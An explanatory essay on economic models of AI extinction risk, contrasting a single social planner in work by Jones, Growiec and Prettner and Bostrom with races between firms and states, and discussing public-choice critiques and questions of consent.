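# The single social planner in economic models of AI risk, and what changes when firms and states race

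## What a social planner is, and who decides about AI in practice

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could make people much richer, but some of the researchers who build it warn that it could also kill everyone. Several economists have tried to work out how much of that risk the added wealth would justify. They usually imagine a *social planner*, a single decision-maker who controls every choice in the economy and maximizes the welfare of everyone included in the model. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones finds that, under one set of assumptions, the planner should run AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction. Under other assumptions, the planner should run it for 4.5 years or not at all. In practice, no person, company or government can make this choice for the world. The speed of AI development depends on competing companies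 and rival states, each acting in its own interest.

In his paper, Jones asks whether society should shut AI down "even setting aside the important issue of how that could be achieved". The abstract of the published version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), asks under what conditions "we" should continue or stop the rapid progress of AI, where "we" means all of humanity acting as one. The blogger harsimony, in *Modifying Jones’ AI Dilemma Model*, also assumes that society can make a collective decision about AI, but adds that this is "a big if!"

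### What the planner maximizes

A planner needs some way of ranking possible futures. Economists supply one in the form of a *welfare function*, a formula that turns a whole future into a single number. Jones uses a common one:

U = ∫ e^(−ρt) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt, summed from today onwards without end.

Here N(t) is the number of people alive at time t and c(t) is each person's consumption. The function u gives the *utility* of that consumption, which is how good a year of life at that standard is for the person living it. The term e^(−ρt) reduces the weight of later years at a steady rate ρ. Death has a utility of zero, so after extinction all the utility of later years is lost.

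In the simplest version of the model, the planner decides only how much to use AI, which Jones writes as T. Using AI multiplies consumption by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate that AI makes possible, and cuts humanity's chance of survival to e^(−δT), where δ is the risk of extinction from each further period of use. The planner picks the T that gives the highest expected welfare, which is the chance of survival times the welfare of those who survive. All the growth and all the danger arrive at once, so T measures the amount of AI use rather than calendar time. In its summary of a talk by Jones, the Princeton lecture series Markus' Academy suggests thinking of T as "years of use". A T of 40 therefore means enough AI use to deliver at once what 40 years of growth at rate g would.

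This formula contains numbers of people and consumption per person, but not who builds the most capable AI system first. A planner who maximizes it has no reason to care whether that is an American or a Chinese company, or which shareholders profit. The companies and states themselves may care a great deal.

The shape of u has a large effect on the answer. A second car adds less to a life than the first, so economists draw utility as a curve that flattens as consumption rises. The parameter γ (gamma) measures how quickly it flattens. Jones sets today's average American consumption at 1 and the utility of a year at that level at about 6. With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds about 0.7, so a tenfold rise takes utility from 6 to 8.3, and utility has no upper limit. With γ = 2, a tenfold rise takes utility only from 6 to 6.9, and even unlimited consumption cannot raise it above 7. A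 planner with γ = 2 would lose 6 through extinction and could gain at most 1 from higher consumption, so it accepts far less risk of extinction than a planner with γ = 1.

### The planner as a yardstick

Economists usually use such a planner as a standard of comparison, without supposing that one exists. In *Lecture 10*, from a university macroeconomics course, Chen (2025) compares two ways of running the same economy. In one, households and firms choose what is best for themselves, and their combined decisions determine wages and prices. In the other, an "imaginary and benevolent social planner" decides who gets what. If the results are the same, there is no efficiency reason to interfere with the market. Otherwise, the difference shows how far the market falls short.

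The first of these outcomes is an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no actor would gain by changing only its own. Suppose two firms can each develop AI slowly or fast, and a slow firm earns 2 while a fast one earns 3, whatever the other does. The first number in each cell is Firm A's payoff and the second is Firm B's.

| | Firm B slow | Firm B fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A slow | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |
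| Firm A fast | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |

The only equilibrium is the cell in which both go fast. A planner who added up the payoffs would pick the same cell, since its total of 6 is the highest in the table. Similarly, the first welfare theorem is the general result that, under certain conditions, a competitive market reaches an outcome in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. *Lecture 09* of the same course calls the planner "a good benchmark" because the market's solution and the planner's are often alike. It also notes that the theorem's conditions do not always hold.

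One of those conditions is the absence of *externalities*. An externality is a cost or benefit of an actor's choice that falls on others and that the actor does not take into account. Pollution is the textbook case. Suppose now that each firm that goes fast imposes a cost of 2 on the other firm, for example by raising the odds of an accident that would hurt both. The fast firm's payoff of 3 already includes its own share of the danger.

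| | Firm B slow | Firm B fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A slow | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Firm A fast | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each firm still earns 1 more by going fast, whatever its rival does, so both go fast and the total is 2. The planner would have both go slow, for a total of 4. The lecture notes *Competitive equilibrium vs social planner* work through the same problem for a whole economy in which production harms everyone. Each person's output adds almost nothing to the harm, so each person ignores their own contribution, and together they produce more than the planner would.

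Whether firms go too fast depends on how the harm to others compares with the private gain from speed, so an externality alone does not prove that they do. If a fast firm reduced its rival's payoff by only half a unit, each firm would end with 2.5 when both went fast and 2 when both went slow, and the planner would let them continue at the fast pace. For AI, nobody has measured either the harm or the gain with any confidence.

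### Two games that rivals might be playing

The second table is also a *prisoner's dilemma*. In the story behind the name, a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each a lighter punishment for confessing. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both confess than if both keep quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives the general form. T is the payoff for defecting alone (the temptation, unrelated to Jones's T), R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and S for cooperating alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S, and the two firms' payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit that order.

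The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs for the argument to work. A firm in this position would race even if it were certain that its rival meant to hold back, so in a game played once, neither better information about the rival nor warmer relations with it would slow the firm down. The firm would slow down only if something changed its payoffs, such as a law, a penalty, or the prospect of meeting the same rival again.

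A *stag hunt* differs in just this respect. Two hunters can together bring down a stag, or each can catch a hare alone. *The Stag Hunt*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the game these payoffs, with "slow" here standing for the stag and "fast" for the hare:

| | Firm B slow | Firm B fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A slow | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Firm A fast | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Firm B goes slow, Firm A earns 4 by going slow and only 2 by racing. If Firm B races, Firm A does better by racing too. The game therefore has two equilibria, as the encyclopedia article *Stag hunt* notes, while the prisoner's dilemma has one. Which equilibrium the firms reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these payoffs, a firm does better by going slow if it thinks the chance that its rival will go slow is above one in three.

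In a stag hunt, the outcome a planner would choose is an equilibrium. Rivals who reach it have no reason to leave it, so they need assurance about what the others will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would abandon that outcome unless something held them to it. Much of the disagreement about AI is over which game describes it better. The answer depends on how large the winner's prize is and how much of a catastrophe the winner would suffer too.

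### Who sets the pace in late 2026

The real race has more than two players. Four American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, release many of the leading systems. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Hindi daily Amar Ujala, counts 12 models that they launched between 7 October and 18 November 2026 and 44 over the year to that point, including 14 from OpenAI. Their Chinese rivals include Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, all of which appear in Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026).

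These developers depend on whoever supplies their computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. Epoch AI estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The estimate is rough because the group's records do not capture every owner of chips. The cloud companies in turn depend on chip designers, chiefly Nvidia, along with AMD, Huawei, Google and Amazon. Google is a model developer, a cloud company and a chip designer. It held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, largely in chips of its own design, Epoch AI reports, and it rents capacity to firms whose models compete with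 its own.

Governments have other powers, such as export controls and safety laws. The United States restricts China's access to high-end chips, though it has licensed some sales, including Nvidia's H200 processors, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that California has put forward safety proposals that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories, and that a member of Congress has released a new draft of a federal bill. Even if all of this became law, American officials would have no authority over a laboratory in China. Together, the two countries would have wide reach, since they hold 90% of global computing power, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*.

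An agreement between the United States and China is the nearest thing to a social planner that anyone could build at present, and the two governments are far from reaching one. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for communicating about incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, who calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026).

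Each of these actors controls part of Jones's T, and none controls all of it. People who accept this still disagree about how useful the planner's optimum is. Some consider it a useful benchmark, because nobody can tell whether the world is moving too fast without some idea of the right speed. Critics answer that nobody faces the planner's choice, since a company or a state can choose only its own speed and has to guess how the others will respond. Economists who model AI as a race replace the planner with rivals and often find that the rivals overshoot the optimum, taking more risk than any of them would choose for the world. Others think rivals may restrain themselves, because the people who run a company or a state would die in the same catastrophe as everyone else.

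## Models that compute an optimal level of AI risk

Whatever one thinks of the social planner, the planner's problem has a definite solution, and reaching it takes only a few lines of algebra. In the simplest version of the model, Jones has the planner choose the T that maximizes expected welfare:

EU = e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c), where c = e^(gT)

Here c is how many times richer people become, and multiplying by N/ρ sums the same yearly utility over N people and all future years, discounted at the rate ρ.

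### How long to run the AI

Suppose the planner is considering one more year of use. With probability δ it ends the world, which costs each person u(c) in every year to come. Otherwise it raises everyone's consumption by a fraction g, that is, by g·c. If u′(c) stands for the utility of one extra unit of consumption, each person gains g·c·u′(c) in every year to come. The planner carries on while the gain exceeds the expected loss and stops when the two are equal:

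δ · (N/ρ) · u(c) = g · (N/ρ) · c · u′(c)

N/ρ stands on both sides and cancels. Dividing what remains by δ·c·u′(c) gives Jones's condition:

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)·c)

The quantity v(c) is the *value of a year of life*. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) turns utility into an amount of consumption, and dividing again by c turns that amount into years of consumption. Jones starts from a typical US estimate that values the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is around $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

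As people get richer, v(c) rises because they value extra consumption less and staying alive more. The planner therefore runs the AI until v rises from 6 to g/δ. Jones calculates this for growth of 10% a year, five times the average US rate over the past 150 years, and for two levels of danger that he calls "completely made up".

| | Years of use, δ = 1% | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction | Years of use, δ = 2% |
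|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% | 0 |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

With δ = 1%, g/δ is 10. If γ = 1, v(c) equals 6 + ln c and reaches 10 when consumption is 55 times today's. At 10% growth that takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%. If γ = 2, v(c) equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption is 1.57 times today's. With δ = 2%, g/δ is 5, and the planner never starts because the value of a year of life, v(c), is already 6.

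The decision to start does not depend on γ, because Jones sets today's v at 6 for every value of γ. The planner starts whenever δ is below g/6, which is 1.67% for growth of 10%, and γ only determines how long to continue. With γ = 1, the planner stops at T = 1/δ − 6/g, so a safer AI leads the planner to accept more total risk. If δ fell from 1% to 0.5%, the planner would run the AI for 140 years instead of 40 and accept a 50% chance of extinction instead of 33%, because the lower annual risk would justify many more years of growth. With γ = 2, the same improvement in safety raises the total risk only from 4% to 5%.

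### Why the number of people drops out

Population size does not change the planner's stopping point. Everyone in the model shares both the growth and the risk, so doubling N doubles the number of lives at stake and the number of people who get richer, which doubles both sides of the condition. The weight on future years also cancels. Extinction takes away all later years, and survivors enjoy their higher consumption in all of them, so 1/ρ multiplies both sides. Steady population growth at a rate n only changes ρ to ρ − n, which cancels too.

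A planner for eight billion people, a planner for one country and a single person thinking only of herself would therefore all pick the same T if they had the same consumption and the same γ. This is probably the best reason to take the planner seriously. An economist who advises on taxes or trade has to judge whose gains outweigh whose losses, but in Jones's model the interests of humanity and the average person coincide, so nobody has to decide how many people count.

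The result assumes that the people who gain from growth are the same people who bear the risk. If everyone bore the risk but only half the population got the growth, the right-hand side would contain N/2, and the planner would not start unless g/δ exceeded 12. People also differ in how much they would gamble, since v(c) is lower for the poor than for the rich. The result also depends on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones does this because each individual faces a 10% chance of dying either way, but he notes that many people feel the first is worse. A planner who agreed with them would accept less risk.

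### The largest single gamble worth taking

In his second model Jones replaces the continuing danger with a single one. Society adopts AI once, at a risk δ that everyone dies on the spot. If it survives, consumption grows at 10% a year instead of 2%. The *risk cutoff* is the highest δ at which adopting AI still raises expected welfare:

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI, if all goes well)

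Two other papers compute such cutoffs for different gains and choosers. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider *transformative AI*, which can do every economically valuable task better than people. They imagine a "benevolent social planner" who acts for humankind, and elsewhere call the same chooser the representative individual. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the standpoint of only the people alive today. In his simplest model, he counts years of life and ignores consumption.

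| Model | Gain if AI goes well | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, γ = 1.01 | 10% growth | 35% |
| Jones, γ = 2 | 10% growth | 4.9% |
| Jones, γ = 2 | Infinite consumption at once | 7.1% |
| Jones, γ = 2 | 10% growth and half the mortality | 29% |
| Growiec and Prettner, γ = 1 | 30% growth | 45% |
| Growiec and Prettner, γ = 2 | 30% growth | 0.001% |
| Bostrom | 60 years of life left instead of 40 | 33% |
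| Bostrom | 1,400 years of life left instead of 40 | 97% |

Jones's 4.9% cutoff comes from comparing welfare with and without AI. With γ = 2, the utility of a year at consumption c is 7 − 1/c. The model discounts future utility at 2% a year, half for mortality and half for impatience net of births. Consumption grows at 2% a year without AI and 10% with it. Welfare is then 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325 without AI and 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7 with it, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%. Infinite consumption from the first day would only remove the second term, raising welfare to 350 and the cutoff to 7.1%.

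Longer life affects the first term, which is far larger. If AI also cuts mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the 0.02 in the formula becomes 0.015. Welfare then rises to 458 and the cutoff to 29%. Jones explains that mortality and extinction come "in the same units". A second century of life is as valuable as the first, while additional consumption is worth less the more people already have.

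In Jones's model, a planner who gives later generations more weight accepts less risk if AI leaves mortality unchanged, but more if AI lengthens lives. When Jones gives those generations much more weight and assumes infinite consumption, the cutoff for γ = 2 falls from 7% to 3% with unchanged mortality. If AI halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too. Some of this increase comes from population growth, since Jones holds the birth rate constant while deaths fall. He checks the point with a simpler case, in which the number of births each year is constant, everyone lives equally long and the future counts in full. Doubling the length of life then doubles total welfare, so a utilitarian would accept a risk of up to 50%.

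Bostrom's 97% cutoff comes from an extreme case of the same reasoning. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI medicine held everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left, which makes the cutoff 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the cutoff would be 33%. Bostrom thinks the right comparison is with a patient who will die without a dangerous operation.

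AI gives Growiec and Prettner's planner faster growth but no extra years of life. The figures in the table assume a 3% discount rate and compare 30% growth with 1.75% growth in a world where AI never takes over. Growiec and Prettner also calculate the shortest time before certain extinction that would still make AI worth having. It is 42 years with γ = 1 and 379 years with γ = 2. The 379-year figure is equivalent to the cutoff of one in 100,000, because at a 3% discount rate everything beyond year 379 carries about one 100,000th of the weight of the whole future.

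Another of their results cannot be right. They report that with γ = 2 the planner would accept a 30% risk of immediate extinction and a second 30% risk later, provided the second came at least 1,785 years after the first. A planner who refuses any risk above one in 100,000 would refuse the first 30% regardless of what came later.

### How much to spend on making AI safer

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the arrival of AI as given and asks what share of GDP should go to reducing the risk. The decision-maker is now a "representative agent" with American levels of consumption and the American value of life, so in effect one nation decides. The agent consumes whatever it does not spend on safety. The risk arises once, at the end of a period of about ten years.

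The best share of GDP, s, satisfies a condition with three factors:

s/(1 − s) = (effectiveness of spending) × (risk of extinction) × (value of remaining life)

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first uses low round numbers: 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk, and 180 years of consumption for the value of an average American's remaining life ($10 million divided by $56,000). Their product implies that the nation should spend 1.8% of GDP.

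His full model assumes that each further dollar removes less risk than the one before. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Optimal national spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The optimum is this high because the average American's remaining life is still worth about 120 years of consumption when the danger arrives. Each person would therefore pay half a percent of that, or 60% of a year's income, to eliminate the removable risk.

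| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

In some cases the optimal amount to spend is zero. Roughly, the first dollar is worth spending only if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years before the danger arrives, and the amount people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, measured in years of income. In the baseline these are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, so the product is 3. If the initial risk were 0.1%, the product would be 0.3 and the nation should spend nothing.

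Since nobody knows these numbers, Jones draws them at random 10 million times, with the initial risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best share averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in about two-thirds of the draws and zero in the rest. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

Jones calls the baseline selfish because it gives no weight to future generations. The 15.8% figure is the share of income that the average American would want all Americans to pay, not what a selfish individual would pay alone. Risk in the model depends on total spending, so one American who gave up 15.8% of her income would be poorer but hardly any safer. A nation therefore needs some way to make everyone pay.

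Growiec and Prettner calculate what a planner for the whole world would sacrifice and get much larger amounts. Even with γ = 1, the more tolerant case, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because consumption in the world without that risk grows at 30% a year, fast enough to recover from the cut in about seven years.

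### When to launch

In the models described so far, the planner has no reason to wait. Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI until safety work has made it less dangerous, and he cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that irreversible harm can justify slower adoption. Delay is central to Bostrom's main models, in which the world's present population, again treated as a single decision-maker, chooses a launch date.

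Waiting has a price, because people go on dying of other causes. Let m₀ be the yearly rate of death before launch, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Safety work reduces the probability of catastrophe p at a rate r. In a year of waiting the population gains r·p in safety. It also loses the share m₀ who die before the launch, each of whom had a chance 1 − p of a very long life. Setting the two against each other, with a small correction for the years that people live while they wait, gives the risk at which to stop waiting:

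p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If the risk is already below p*, the population should launch at once. The formula gives these waits:

| Yearly cut in risk from safety work | Launch when risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

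The optimal wait is longest when safety work moves at a moderate speed, because waiting achieves little if the work is very slow and the work is soon done if it is very fast. If people discount the future at 3% a year, the 9.4-year wait lengthens to 11.3 years, since centuries of extra life then count for less. Bostrom also finds that the waits lengthen somewhat if people are averse to gambling with their years of life, and shorten if life after AI is better as well as longer.

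Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety work proceeds at a constant rate. Before a highly capable AI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the real system, they can test it directly and use it to help with the work. Bostrom supposes that progress is then very rapid for the first weeks or months, still fast for about another year, and slower after that. In many of his scenarios the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is therefore to finish building the system and then pause for some months or a few years before putting it into wide use. If the population can also choose how fast to build, it often does best to build quickly so that the productive pause starts sooner.

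In a further version, the population does not know how dangerous the finished system is. It starts by treating seven levels of risk between 1% and 99% as equally likely, and it runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 30% of the time. The best plan is now to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a launch date in advance. This assumes a decision-maker who can wait for the results and is willing to act on them.

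Bostrom acknowledges that assuming a single chooser leaves out a lot. The old and the ill have less time to wait, so they should prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy. Even without rivalry, then, the best date for the population as a whole will not suit everyone. He adds that nobody fully controls the timing.

### Which quantities move the answer

The risk cutoffs in these models range from 0.001% to 97%. The models can still be useful, because each one specifies a decision-maker, a goal and a formula, so a reader can trace the differences to particular assumptions. That is hard to do with an argument in words.

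The widest gap between two models that share a value of γ occurs at γ = 2 with no gain in life expectancy, where Jones's cutoff is 4.9% and Growiec and Prettner's is 0.001%, although they assume much faster growth. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence minimum, at which utility is zero, and their results fit a starting level of about 47,000 times that minimum. If consumption today is $40,000 a person, the minimum would be less than a dollar a year. With γ = 2, their formula for utility is 1 − 1/c, so v(c) equals c − 1, and a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Utility at that starting level is already so close to its maximum that growth can add almost nothing. Using Jones's value of 6 in Growiec and Prettner's formula, with everything else unchanged, raises their cutoff to about 8%.

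Jones and Bostrom differ mainly in how they assume AI affects the length of life. Bostrom also ignores future generations, but this matters less, since Jones counts them and still reaches 91% when AI halves mortality and later generations carry enough weight.

Some quantities have little or no effect on the results of these models. In Jones's model, the number of people does not affect the stopping point, and γ does not affect whether the planner starts. In Bostrom's timing model, once life after AI is good enough, making it a thousand times better hardly changes the launch date, because the main concern is then surviving to reach it.

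## The objection that nobody makes the planner's choice

The planner in these models can set the world's use of AI at any level, wants whatever is best for everyone, and has the authority to decide on everyone's behalf. Critics object that no such decision-maker exists. Their objection combines separate complaints about power, motives and authority, and readers can accept one while rejecting the others.

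The complaint about power is that nobody could carry out the optimum, since each company or state controls only part of T. The complaint about motives is that the people who make decisions about AI want things besides the welfare of humanity, such as profit or an advantage over a rival. The complaint about authority is that even a capable and well-meaning decision-maker would have no right to stake eight billion people's lives without asking them. Meeting one complaint doesn't meet the others. A dictator of the whole world would have the power, but perhaps not the motives and certainly not the authority, and a worldwide referendum could give authority to a body that had no means of closing a laboratory.

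### What the modellers concede about power

Jones, harsimony and Bostrom mostly accept the objection that nobody has the planner's power. Jones sets aside the question of how anyone could achieve a shutdown, and harsimony doubts that society can decide collectively at all. Bostrom is more explicit, writing that he has treated the launch date "as if the world had a knob for different dates", which the reader only has to turn to the right setting. He says that in reality nobody has full control and different actors want different dates.

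Bostrom also builds part of this concession into his models. In several versions, the population chooses only how long to pause once a highly capable system exists. He explains that the time it takes to build one depends largely on technical difficulty and on investment that "intense competitive dynamics" currently drive, while company leaders or policymakers may have more say over the pause. They may still have little room to pause, since he puts the leading developer's current lead at a few months. A developer that paused alone for as long as his models often recommend could lose its lead before the pause ended.

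For these reasons, Bostrom says, his analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations". When he discussed the paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter predicted that people would quote it in favour of acceleration anyway, and Bostrom agreed this was plausible. The Swedish mathematician Häggström is harsher in *Full speed ahead!*. He thinks the limits Bostrom sets on his analysis let him disown conclusions that policymakers may well draw from it.

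If the world should launch AI once the risk falls to 19%, that remains true even if nobody can arrange it. But the concession limits how a particular reader can use the result. The best choice for a government that controls only its own country's use of AI may be quite different from that country's part in the planner's optimum.

### The benevolent despot

Economists questioned the assumption of a benevolent ruler long before anyone modelled AI. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell criticised the tax theorists of his day for assuming that the state would do whatever was best for the public. The American economist James Buchanan took up this criticism in his Nobel lecture, *The Constitution of Economic Policy* (1986). In his summary of Wicksell's advice, economists should "cease acting as if government were a benevolent despot" (quoted in Dallas Fed, 2003). In a blunter version, which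 appears in Deeshaa's *The Political Economy of James Buchanan* (2025), he tells them to "cease and desist" from advising despots who do not exist.

Buchanan helped found *public choice*, a school that studies politics with the tools economists use for markets. Its members assume that voters, politicians and officials pursue their own ends, as buyers and sellers do. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Interview with James Buchanan*, he recalls that in one of his first articles, in 1949, he asked economists what model of politics they were assuming when they recommended a tax. The same question applies to economic models of AI risk. An economist in Buchanan's tradition would want to know who will decide, and what that person stands to gain, before working out how much risk of extinction is worth taking.

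The school assumes less about motives than its critics often suppose. Buchanan explains in his Nobel lecture, in a passage that the blog Cafe Hayek (2017) reproduces, that people only have to value their own economic interest as one good among others and need not care about money or position above all else.

With Jones's numbers, a little self-interest could change the decision. At a risk of 2% per year of use, one more year of AI gives each person an expected loss of 2% of a utility of 6, or 0.12, and growth worth 0.10, so the planner refuses. If the head of a company cared about everyone exactly as the planner does, but profit or fame made the growth worth a quarter more to him, he would count the gain as 0.125 and go ahead.

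Selfishness alone would not have this effect, since a selfish person with average consumption picks the same T as Jones's planner. Her choice differs from the planner's when AI gives her something it does not give others. Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as reasons some people might want AI sooner than their own health and safety would justify.

The bias can also favour delay. Bostrom imagines decision-makers who are never very old or very sick. Each generation of them would prefer to wait a few decades, and the next would have its own reasons to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent this endless postponement, and he worries about it more where a single dominant actor or an international body controls the timing. A real-world planner, if one existed, might therefore launch later than the optimal time.

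Buchanan's argument applies to company directors as much as to ministers, although it is sometimes taken as a case for leaving industry alone. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* warns that governments trying to correct a market failure may cause an equally serious "policy failure", which is a reason to compare the two. Reason's *Camelot Will Not Return* also argues that nothing in public choice shows an unregulated industry is better in principle, and that people have to compare the alternatives case by case. Even a slow, self-interested regulator could do better than a race between self-interested competitors.

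Wicksell's own remedy, as Buchanan describes it in the interview, was to improve the rules rather than expect politicians to behave differently under the old ones. An economist who followed that advice would stop looking for the best T and instead ask which laws, taxes or treaties would lead self-interested companies and states to choose something close to it.

### Who may gamble with everyone's life

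Even perfect motives would not settle who is entitled to decide. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi approaching a drawbridge that has begun to rise. The driver could save five minutes by jumping the gap, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and he asks his passengers whether he should try. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström points out that the driver at least asked, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was about to release GPT-5 after asking few or perhaps none of the eight billion people it might put at risk.

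Häggström argues that AI companies need "democratically legitimate collective consent". He thinks the medical rule, which requires a patient's informed consent before a dangerous operation, does not fit AI. If every person on Earth had a veto, no project that affected many people could go ahead, and if people had anything less than a veto, some of them would bear the risk without having consented. In his view, collective consent would require elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaign and voters who understood the subject. In his later essay, he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population and complains that Bostrom says "not a word about consent".

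Wicksell had run into the same problem with taxes. He distrusted justice handed down by superiors, which "always smacks of condescension or contempt" (quoted in Thomas, *Knut Wicksell*). He therefore wanted to move from majority rule towards unanimity, so that nobody had to pay for something that did them no good. Buchanan (2003) admits that this "seems institutionally impractical". To solve this, he and Gordon Tullock distinguished a legislature's everyday decisions from decisions about the rules it works under in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). People who would never agree on each tax might still agree on how to decide about taxes. For AI, the equivalent would be broad agreement on who may approve a dangerous system and on what evidence, without agreement on the right amount of risk.

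How much this matters depends on how much people disagree. If everyone had the same consumption and the same γ, they would all agree with the planner's decision, satisfying even Wicksell's test of unanimity. But consumption varies widely. The figures below apply Jones's formula, with γ = 2, to people who consume half, the same as, or double the American average. They assume that AI adds 10% to everyone's consumption for each year of use, at a risk of 1%. Jones notes that rich and poor would disagree, but he does not calculate these cases.

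| Consumption per year | Value of a year of life, v(c) | Years of AI use this person would choose | Resulting risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 2.5 | 11.5 | 11% |
| $40,000 | 6 | 4.5 | 4% |
| $80,000 | 13 | 0 | 0% |

The planner's choice of 4.5 years would suit neither the first person nor the third. The third would face a 4% chance of death for growth that she did not think worth any risk. The formula also can't represent the preferences of the poorest people, although they face the same risk of death. It makes life on less than about $5,700 a year worse than death, but only because Jones fitted it to average Americans.

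The dispute over authority also came up in the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, which compares developing AI to a dangerous operation. A commenter objected that Bostrom had left out the patient's own preferences and given the decision to "a utilitarian social planner". Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, but someone might still want to analyse the trade-offs to help inform it. He said people can study the consequences of AI in the same way, regardless of who ought to decide. He added that the outcome will probably depend on processes that are neither morally optimal nor as legitimate as they could be, so the main question may be how various people should try to nudge it.

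Bostrom is right that one can analyse a choice without claiming the right to make it. But the comparison with surgery is misleading, because a patient can avoid an operation by refusing it, whereas someone who refused to take a chance on AI would still be exposed to it. His last remark also changes the problem, because the model finds the best date for someone who controls it, and a person who can only nudge the date also needs to know how others will react.

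Häggström's position also has a weakness. He treats not building AI as the option that needs nobody's permission, but if Bostrom is right about what AI medicine could do, people would also die because of the delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and a majority that voted to wait would be deciding for those among them whom AI might have saved. A vote to wait differs from a vote to build mainly because the survivors of a mistaken delay can change their minds, while extinction is irreversible.

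### Two countries that share one risk

Suppose the objection no longer applies within either of two equally sized countries, because each government fully controls the use of AI within its borders, cares only about its own citizens' welfare and has their consent. The world still has no planner. Adding a second country to Jones's model shows how much that matters. This calculation is not in his paper, but it uses his formulas and numbers: 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use, γ = 2, and a year of life worth 6 years of consumption at the start.

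Each country gets growth only from its own AI, but an accident in either would kill everyone in both. Country A's expected welfare is then:

e^(−δ(T_A + T_B)) · u(c_A), where c_A = e^(gT_A) and u(c) = 7 − 1/c

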